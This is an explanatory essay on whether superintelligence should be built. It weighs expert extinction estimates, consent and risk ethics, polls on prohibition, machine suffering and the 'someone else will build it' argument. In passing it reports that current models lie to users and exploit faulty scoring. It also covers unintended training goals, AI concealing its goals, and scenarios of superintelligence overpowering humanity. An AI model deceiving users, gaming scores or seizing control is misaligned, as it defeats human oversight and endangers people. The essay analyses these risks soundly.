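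Assuming the earlier claims are true, someone who gives each of the last three a 30% probability gets about a 3% risk of catastrophe, while someone who gives each 90% gets 73%. The evidence doesn't rule out either set of probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares have not established that catastrophe is nearly certain, but nobody has shown that the risk is negligible.

### Is a 10% risk acceptable?

The case against building superintelligence doesn't depend on catastrophe being nearly certain. Scher and colleagues state the more widely held argument: "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They point out that societies take strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

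American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a given reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% per year, a hundred times that target. Serious core damage also does not necessarily kill anyone. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, caused no known deaths.

But regulators can be strict with reactors partly because there are other ways to make electricity. If only a superintelligence could prevent most deaths from ageing, a strict limit would do far more harm. In the worked example from Bostrom's model, a 10% risk is low enough to justify a launch if only people now alive count, but about ten times too high if future generations count fully. The comparison with reactors is therefore not a decisive argument against launching for someone who cares only about people alive today and expects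 enormous benefits.

The nuclear comparison is more persuasive about the burden of proof. An operator has to show that a reactor is safe enough before running it. Regulators can judge even an unbuilt design because they have earlier reactors, component tests and mature theory. Barrett and colleagues class superintelligence as unprecedented in kind, with no predecessors or mature theory, so nobody can check an argument about its safety against experience. A developer today could not show that the risk was below 10%, let alone one in 10,000. Under nuclear rules, a regulator would refuse the licence for that reason alone.

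### What experts estimate

The 10% figure comes largely from surveys. The best-known has had four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew answers from 2,778 researchers. For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed those of people it had invited by mistake.

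*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports a survey in which researchers gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% the year before. About a quarter gave at least 25%. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, so they don't measure current opinion. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to.

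In 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people before a summit on existential risk. Most of them work on such risks because they already consider them serious, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from 2026, put different questions to a standing panel of AI experts, who considered two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and with rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

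| Source | Asked in | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | 10% |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
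| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | The same | 10% |

The summit answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which could happen without any deaths. The panel's question doesn't cover disempowerment, and a catastrophe that met its threshold could leave 90% of humanity alive.

Several well-known researchers gave their own assessments of the risk in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano, an alignment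 researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

The non-profit Palisade Research also filmed interviews with current and former staff of the leading AI laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, so the interviews show that some serious researchers think the risk is this high, but not how many do.

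These figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods. A 10% risk within a decade is about 1% a year, while 10% by 2100 is about 0.14% a year. Most of the estimates also allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. If someone puts the overall risk at 10%, expects all of it to come from superintelligence, and thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds one, their estimate of the risk if one is built is 20%. People deciding whether to build one need this second kind of estimate, which the surveys do not collect directly.

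In a newer survey, which asked about policy instead, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Someone could hold that view without expecting extinction, for instance out of concern about jobs or cyberattacks.

### Doubts about superintelligence itself

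Many sceptics reject the idea of superintelligence before considering its risks. In July 2026, a computing veteran replied in the online magazine Persuasion to an article it had published by ControlAI's founder. He argued that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that comparing machines with people is futile. In his view, passing the bar exam doesn't make a program a competent lawyer. He also argued that self-improvement can't run away because almost every real process eventually levels off.

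He is right about exams, but a system far better than people at hacking, persuasion, planning and biology would be dangerous whether or not intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Self-improvement may well level off, but nobody has given a reason why it should do so near the human level. He also objects that machines will not "grow their own goals", but the claim is that training can give them goals their makers did not intend, as happened with the CoinRun agent.

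Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. This criticism has some merit. If superintelligence means the ability to outwit everyone at everything, including war, then Overpowers follows almost automatically, as it does under the British bill's definition. The dispute is then about Reachable, because present techniques might produce an AI that is brilliant at science but could not defeat an army.

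*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the sceptical outlook the replacement doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military or economic order. Adherents of what the paper calls the dominance doctrine agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence may be near and would be overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree with the book about alignment, because they expect the makers of superintelligence to control it.

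### Risks that AI could remove

The Persuasion critic's main objection is that talk of doom ignores the threats AI could reduce. An AI that can design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and other systems might help deflect an asteroid or keep food supplies from collapsing. He suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual argument, and finds the result much more plausible.

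The value of using AI to prevent other catastrophes depends on how likely those catastrophes are. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. Man-made dangers are larger. In the rapid-progress scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 at 15% from all causes and 10% from AI. On those figures, other causes account for roughly five percentage points, so even if AI could eliminate those other risks, it would remove less risk than the experts think it adds.

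The subtraction is rough because the medians may come from different people and AI's protective effects may already have lowered the figure for other causes. Still, a net benefit would require AI to be much less dangerous than the panel expects. As with ageing research, narrower systems may be able to design vaccines without the larger risk.

### Whether alignment is solvable

A better argument from the book's critics is that training differs from evolution. Nobody supervised evolution, as Kraus points out, but developers can pause training, test a model in unusual situations and change what they reward. They can also use today's systems to help align the next ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

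They also argue that the results of tests on weak systems will not carry over to the first system able to kill everyone, just as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus replies that they never explain why the two kinds of system should be so sharply separated. If capability rises in small steps, developers may learn something useful at each one.

Present evidence is mixed. Models accept instructions and do much useful work, but Scher and colleagues note that models still lie to users and exploit faulty scoring despite their developers' best efforts to stop them. Developers have not solved these problems, which are probably easier than aligning a superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues point out that the book assumes present training methods. A different method that produced honest systems would not refute the book's argument but would make it irrelevant.

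### What the numbers are worth

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims need to be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the book, and argues that it offers too little evidence for so large a claim. Hinton concedes that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

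Survey answers also change with the wording of the question. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. If wording can shift a forecast by 56 years, a median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is no basis for precise calculation.

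But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can assure the public that it is below 1%, which strengthens the case for making developers prove safety first. Researchers can also test parts of the argument without risking everyone's life. They can check whether more capable models conceal their goals more often, or whether alignment methods developed on one generation still work on the next. They would learn more about the danger from these tests than from another survey.

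### Precaution in both directions

Halting development has risks too, so a rule of avoiding possible disasters does not automatically favour it. Barrett and colleagues set out the errors a government could make. If it halts needlessly, its people may lose medical and economic benefits, and the country may fall behind rivals that carried on. If it continues when it should have stopped, the result could be extinction.

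Those errors differ in how far people can correct them. A government that halts can start again later, although it can't bring back the people who died waiting for a cure. A government that continues can still halt, but only until someone builds the fatal system. This difference favours halting if the danger is substantial, but it doesn't show that the danger is substantial. A bare possibility of disaster isn't enough, because that standard would rule out trying anything new.

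### From building to learning

Even if it is wrong to build a superintelligence, it does not follow that it is wrong to learn how. Yudkowsky and Soares' draft treaty, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce, is meant to cover both building and learning. It would forbid activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce one. That reason applies to experiments that train ever more capable systems, since the researchers might build a superintelligence before realising it. It applies much less to theory or to studying existing models.

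For other research, the argument requires a premise about what people will do with the results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds a superintelligence without the new knowledge, and a 30% chance that it would kill everyone if built, for a total risk of 6%. If a published recipe raises the chance of building to 60%, the total risk rises to 18%. But if the same research also shows how to make the system safer, and this cuts the chance that it would kill everyone from 30% to 10%, the total risk returns to 6%.

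So the further premise is that learning how to build a superintelligence would raise the chance that someone builds it by a larger factor than it would lower the danger of building it. Yudkowsky and Soares' own thesis leaves uncertain how much the danger would fall, because it is about systems built on "the present understanding of AI", which research could improve.

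## Consent, and whose interests count

Even if a developer could show that building a superintelligence would probably do far more good than harm, billions of people who never agreed to the risk could object that the decision was not the developer's to make. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an operation that is clearly in the patient's interest, and a company that launched a superintelligence would be exposing everyone to risk. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes this complaint from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

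### Rights against risk

On most views of rights, nobody may kill an innocent person to benefit others. Many philosophers think that exposing someone to a risk of death can also violate their rights, but it is hard to say how large the risk has to be. Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked how unlikely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it is no longer a violation.

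The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* uses driving to show why a right against risk is hard to define. Most people think it wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. A right against every risk would forbid both. A cut-off in between would avoid that, but nobody has found a credible way to set one. The acceptable risk also seems to depend on the benefit, since an ambulance driver may take risks that a joyrider may not.

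Requiring everyone's actual consent would also forbid too much, because a single objector could veto anything, including driving. Anyone who objects to launching a superintelligence therefore has to explain how it differs from driving, and can't just point out that developers lack the consent of all 8 billion people.

The size of the risk is part of the explanation. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one in every 7,000 people. A 10% risk of extinction is 700 times as large. If a developer could show that the risk was one in a million, the objection would be much weaker.

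Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, explores the idea that risk depends on how abnormal the harm would be. Someone making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, but only through a run of abnormal events, whereas a revolver in a game of Russian roulette can fire without anything abnormal happening. On this view, a right against risk can forbid the game and permit the toast without any numerical cut-off. Superintelligence is hard to classify this way because nobody has built one and there is no normal course of events to compare a disaster with, though Yudkowsky and Soares would say that disaster is the normal course.

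Who benefits also matters. *Risk Ethics* describes two principles contrasted by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. On the collectivist principle, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the benefits to anyone outweigh it. This would let developers risk some people's lives for the benefit of others. On the individualist principle, the benefits to the person exposed must outweigh the risk, which lets a small minority block almost any project.

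In 2003, Hansson proposed as a compromise that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this test, because people endangered by other people's cars also depend on ambulances and deliveries, and most are allowed to drive. Building a superintelligence does not currently meet it, because a handful of companies impose the risk and nothing guarantees anyone else a share of the gains.

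### What each person could accept

Contractualism offers another test. T. M. Scanlon, its best-known defender, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. He compares people's complaints one at a time, so many small gains cannot outweigh one person's grave loss.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) applies this to vaccination. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, yet many parents would choose it for their own child.

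Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended ex post contractualism, in which people's complaints depend on the outcomes that will foreseeably occur. On that version, using the riskier vaccine is wrong because a child who dies has a far stronger complaint than one left with a limp. Frick defends the ex ante version, in which complaints depend on each child's prospects at the time of the decision, and on that version using the riskier vaccine is permissible.

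Frick also considers a vaccine that fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for 1,000 whom doctors can already identify from their genes. The death toll is about the same as before. But doctors could not justify this vaccine to those 1,000 children, who have no prospect of benefiting from it, so ex ante contractualism forbids it.

Both versions have problems. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that ex post objections make the risks in most public policy hard to justify, while it is unclear how purely ex ante reasoning differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Purely ex ante reasoning might even permit doctors to kidnap people at random for lethal experiments, if the discoveries improved everyone's prospects enough. Frick answers that the doctors have to justify each stage of the plan, and that once they have seized a particular person, that person's complaint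 is no longer small.

A superintelligence that would bring long life to everyone if it went well resembles the riskier vaccine, because everyone faces the same gamble. If only the rich would get the new medicine, the poor would be like the 1,000 children, bearing the risk with no chance of benefiting.

Bostrom's common good principle, from *Superintelligence* (2014), says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He argues that such a project endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires at least that everyone share in the gains. For example, a company could promise in advance to distribute any profits above a trillion dollars a year to the whole world.

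The principle would bring development closer to meeting Hansson's test, but it only covers who benefits, so a developer could sincerely plan to share everything and still launch without asking anyone. The promise to share can improve people's prospects, but it can't compensate them if the launch kills everyone.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* demands more. It came out on 22 October 2025, less than a year before the British and American bills, and calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also had "strong public buy-in".

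The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that October, and its website showed 134,015 in June 2026. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and eight Nobel laureates. They also include people who agree on little else, such as Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. This breadth is more informative than the total, because anyone can sign and opponents aren't counted.

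Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher who signed, says the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the Statement's word "prohibition", and it leaves out the second condition, public agreement. The Statement would require that agreement even for a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

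The blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, records an argument about whether people should sign such a general statement. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that enforcing it might take a global body with essentially unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger the statement addresses. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. Tegmark is right that people can demand something before they have a detailed plan, but their signatures are then little evidence of which plan they would accept.

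### What the polls asked

The institute released a poll alongside the Statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the research firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", including that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Then 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% said that developers should first confirm that it is safe and controllable. Campaigners cite the combined figure of 64%.

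In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% of Americans surveyed wanted companies to develop superintelligence as quickly as possible, which the report treats as support for the status quo. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes people with no clear view and about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes.

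Among the same respondents, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI. Some of the answers look careless. Nearly a quarter called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to build it, which suggests that they misread the question.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64%. That poll, from May 2023, found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but someone can believe this without wanting a prohibition.

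More recent polls asked about policy or pace. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had likely voters choose between two policies at a time. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, asked about slowing AI down. So did a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

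| Source | When | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | Never 30%, only once safe 34% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Temporary ban, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | The same | Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards? | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
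| The Straits Times, on Reuters/Ipsos | Sept 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Los Angeles Times, on AP-NORC | Published Oct 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Support for the ban that the AI Policy Institute asked about falls by two-thirds when the alternative is strict rules rather than no rules. The ban would have covered any system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, which is much broader than a ban on superintelligence. When the institute asked about superintelligence more directly, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, the answers together suggest that most Americans want AI to continue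 under strict rules and superintelligence to wait. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that they want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### What would count as buy-in

The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in". A favourable poll would be a weak test, because many people know little about what they would be approving. In a survey by the consultancy Public First, 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence. Only 23% thought it was a good idea. Companies could also raise approval by advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls colleagues saying they needed to sell the public on AGI or people would not let them build it.

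These polls cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk. Public support would be more convincing if elected parliaments in many countries passed laws authorizing the risk after public debate, with the safety evidence in the open. Those laws would have democratic authority but not everyone's consent, because a majority that votes to accept a risk of death also accepts it for the minority. Democracies routinely impose smaller risks this way, but it is much more doubtful that a vote could justify a 10% chance of killing everyone, including children and citizens of countries that voted no.

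A reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, has met the Statement's two conditions. He is largely right about those examples. People accepted cars by buying them, and governments required seat belts and set speed limits after people had died. That approach works when a society can survive its early mistakes. But regulators already require evidence that new medicines and nuclear reactors are safe before use.

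### People who die waiting

Supporters of building can reply that people who will die without the technology have not consented to delay either. A ban might deprive some of them of a cure they would gladly have gambled on. If launching and waiting both require everyone's agreement, neither is permissible, so the requirement can't help us choose between them.

Defenders of a ban can answer that killing is worse than failing to save. If a patient died of cancer during a pause, the cancer would be the cause, whereas the developers would have caused any deaths that followed a launch. This is a real difference, but a ban also uses the law to stop people who are trying to help. Drug regulators do the same when they keep an unproven medicine from a dying patient, and many people think the patient should be free to take it. But a patient who takes the medicine risks only their own life, while launching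 a superintelligence to save that patient would risk everyone's.

Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety owe compensation to those whom the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. By the same reasoning, a society that banned superintelligence would owe compensation to the old and the sick, most obviously through generous funding for medical research.

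Ex ante contractualism gives the dying a stronger case. In the worked example from Bostrom's model, where launching today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, someone with 60 years left would lose about 285 expected years of life if the launch happened today instead of in 13 years. Someone with five years left would lose about 600 by waiting. (Both figures are new calculations.) A contractualist who measured complaints in expected years and considered only the largest would therefore launch today, despite the risk.

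Few contractualists would accept this. They can hold that a developer who ends someone's life gives that person a stronger complaint than one who withholds a chance of living centuries longer. The old may not want the launch either, though polls conflict on whether they would object more than the young. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

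### Minds that might suffer

A superintelligence might be conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as pain and pleasure. If so, its interests would count too. Beckers argues in *AAAI* that anyone who takes both superintelligence and machine suffering seriously should want a ban on conscious AI.

People who warn about superintelligence already assume that a machine could have one human mental property, intelligence, to a degree far beyond any human. If machines can also suffer, Beckers sees no reason why their suffering should stop at the human level. Suffering also adds up, since two identical systems in agony suffer twice as much as one, even though together they may be no cleverer. Developers could copy a system millions of times, and a fast one might go through years of pain in the few seconds before anyone noticed a fault.

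Beckers then rejects three excuses for taking the chance:

1. Everything people do might cause terrible suffering. He answers that humanity can be certain of preventing machine suffering by never building such machines, whereas only extinction would be certain to prevent extreme human suffering.
2. The machines might feel equally intense pleasure. He answers that causing suffering is worse than causing the same amount of pleasure is good, and that the gap widens as the intensity rises.
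3. Humans would benefit. He answers that a being's suffering counts equally whatever the being is made of, and that the suffering of machines could far exceed any human gain.

The second answer matters most. If suffering and pleasure count equally, creating a mind that will feel one or the other is worthwhile when the chance of suffering is below 50%. If suffering counts ten times as much, the chance has to be below about 9%. Beckers doesn't estimate the probability that machines would suffer, so his argument depends on the stakes being so large that even a small chance is too much.

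The parallel between intelligence and suffering is also weaker than he suggests, because developers deliberately train systems to be more capable but nobody is trying to make them suffer more. He could reply that a very large number of copies, each in moderate pain, would be enough for his argument.

The argument assumes that machines can be conscious, but not that every superintelligence would be. The ban would not cover a superintelligence that felt nothing. The argument also treats the suffering of possible beings as a strong reason not to create them, but their happiness as only a weak reason to create them. Similarly, many people believe it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony, but see no duty to conceive a happy one.

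The philosopher Thomas Metzinger reached a similar conclusion earlier. Beckers quotes his 2013 principle that people should not create conscious suffering in machines, or even risk its emergence, without good reasons. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. His proposal would restrict learning as well as building, because an experiment could create the suffering it was meant to study.

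### Minds that might be worth more than ours

Torres (2014), in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, explores the opposite possibility, that humanity has a duty to create superintelligence for its own sake. If a human life is worth more than a cricket's because humans can have richer experiences, a superintelligence's life might be worth far more than a human's. Torres extends the philosopher Derek Parfit's impersonal view of extinction to machines, so that never creating superintelligent lives would be a loss comparable to extinction.

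This requires a conscious superintelligence capable of more happiness than all humans together, and a utilitarian ethics that counts the happiness of beings who may never exist as a reason to create them. Torres accepts that the implications are alarming. If such a machine enjoyed torturing people, its pleasure could outweigh their pain, and according to the theory, people should then let it continue. Nozick had invented a similar creature, the utility monster, to show that something was wrong with utilitarianism.

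Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) avoids the sadism. Shiller argues that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires only a fairly small sacrifice. He concludes that if people could design artificial beings with better lives than humans, they should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet's resources to those beings. He assumes that designers could choose the new beings' psychological traits. Developers cannot do that with present training methods, and a launch that killed everyone would not be a small sacrifice.

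Some people in AI have similar sympathies. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites the researcher Hugo de Garis, who has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and succeeded humanity. The page also recounts that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, once called Elon Musk a speciesist for favouring humans over digital life.

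Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about all minds, including ones unlike human minds, and hope that humanity will build superintelligence one day. They oppose building it now because they expect it to kill everyone and destroy what Page and Sutton value. The superintelligence might not be conscious, and even if it were, its goals would probably not include filling the universe with other happy minds. Soares imagines a machine that takes apart inhabited worlds to stage endless, elaborate puppet shows with nobody there to watch.

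This reply accepts that possible minds matter and does not rely on putting humans first. It rests on two uncertain factual claims, that great intelligence can exist without consciousness and that a system with unintended goals would leave little room for anyone else. If the first superintelligence were conscious and enjoyed its existence, the future would not be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to rely on their other objection, that killing everyone who stands in the way of a better future is monstrous whatever comes afterwards.

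Even if a conscious superintelligence left humans alive and in charge, humans might wrong it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that anyone who builds a being whose interests matter has strong reasons to treat it well, and that such a being might have a just claim to political rights. But *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) points out that the usual methods of making AI safe seem to conflict with the conditions in which a rational agent flourishes, because they put the AI's goals, resources and even sense of its own worth under human control. Training a machine to want nothing except to obey might wrong it even if it were perfectly content.

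## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A person can believe that building a superintelligence is too dangerous, or that nobody has the right to impose the risk, and still help build one. The usual justification is that someone else will build it anyway. That can mean that superintelligence is inevitable, that a rival will build it if we don't, or that one person's refusal would make no difference.

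Superintelligence may be avoidable even if no single person or country can prevent it. A company may be able to replace any engineer who resigns, but its engineers could still stop the project by resigning together. Two countries may each be determined to go ahead if the other does, yet both be willing to stop under an agreement. People often treat evidence that nobody can prevent superintelligence alone as evidence that it is inevitable.

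### Is superintelligence inevitable?

*‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang, in a November 2026 post, dismissed as "lazy thinking" the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. His point is that the companies still have a choice, though he doesn't think superintelligence is far off. In TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he says that models no longer lack intelligence, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

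The best argument that superintelligence is inevitable is that algorithmic progress may eventually let more groups build it than anyone could police. For now, few organisations can afford to work at the frontier. Meta alone expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026. A handful of governments could therefore stop the largest projects today, though doing so would get harder each year.

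Even if someone will build a superintelligence eventually, the date still matters. In the worked example from Bostrom's model, waiting nine and a half years cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 19%.

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, offers precedents for restraint in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Cold War rivals agreed to reduce their nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and 98% of nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. These treaties show that states can give up weapons their rivals know how to make. But governments never expected chemical weapons to give them anything like the advantage they expect from superintelligence, so they would be more tempted to cheat.

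### One researcher's refusal

The philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed the claim that refusing makes no difference in a 1975 paper, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as Glover does, will find it hard to refute.

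Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute this argument. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible, but if each did so only when an equally good replacement was waiting, the result would be the same as if they had all refused.

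Glover rejects the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 bandits who rob 100 villagers, each taking one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

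The same reasoning applies to a large AI laboratory, where each researcher's share of the effect is too large to ignore, whether an earlier launch does harm or good. Suppose 1,000 researchers together bring the launch of a superintelligence forward by a year, or about nine hours each. If waiting a year would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, each researcher adds 0.001 percentage points to the risk, or about 80,000 expected deaths. But if the superintelligence could prevent every death, delaying it by nine hours would result in about 62,000 more deaths.

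But if another bandit takes the place of one who refuses, the villagers lose just as many beans. In such cases, Glover looks at side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do more useful work, which the person who takes the job might not have done. Refusing on principle also slightly changes what colleagues consider respectable, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without seeming a hypocrite. Small effects can also grow into what Glover calls spirals. People sell a currency because others are selling it, and one resignation may similarly make the next one easier.

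These effects don't always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking it. Few frontier AI researchers are in that position, since their skills are in demand elsewhere. Their replacements are also likely to come from other AI work, so a resignation may slow the field a little even if the company fills the post. This effect will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

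Some researchers say they stay because whoever replaced them would be less careful. This is a different argument, because it assumes that who does the job matters. It is a good reason to stay only if a careful person can change what the company builds or how safely it builds it. Glover considers a scientist who joins the weapons programme to work as slowly as possible, and warns that someone who deceives colleagues every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

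Others would refuse whatever the consequences. Glover names this position after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that it can mean keeping one's own conscience clear while other people suffer for it. The objection is strong when people would die as a result of the refusal. But if a replacement would do exactly the same work, refusing harms nobody, and a clear conscience is a good enough reason to refuse.

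### One company's refusal

If a leading AI company stopped, its customers, chips and staff would soon move to its rivals. Stopping would probably delay the frontier only by about the length of the company's lead. Unlike an engineer, a company can offer to stop if its competitors do too. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Such an offer could make a real difference if rivals accepted it, but it doesn't commit the company to anything until they do.

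Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, complained in Common Dreams that Wang's post contained no such offer, since Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a deal with China. That goes further than the slowdown Amodei has called for.

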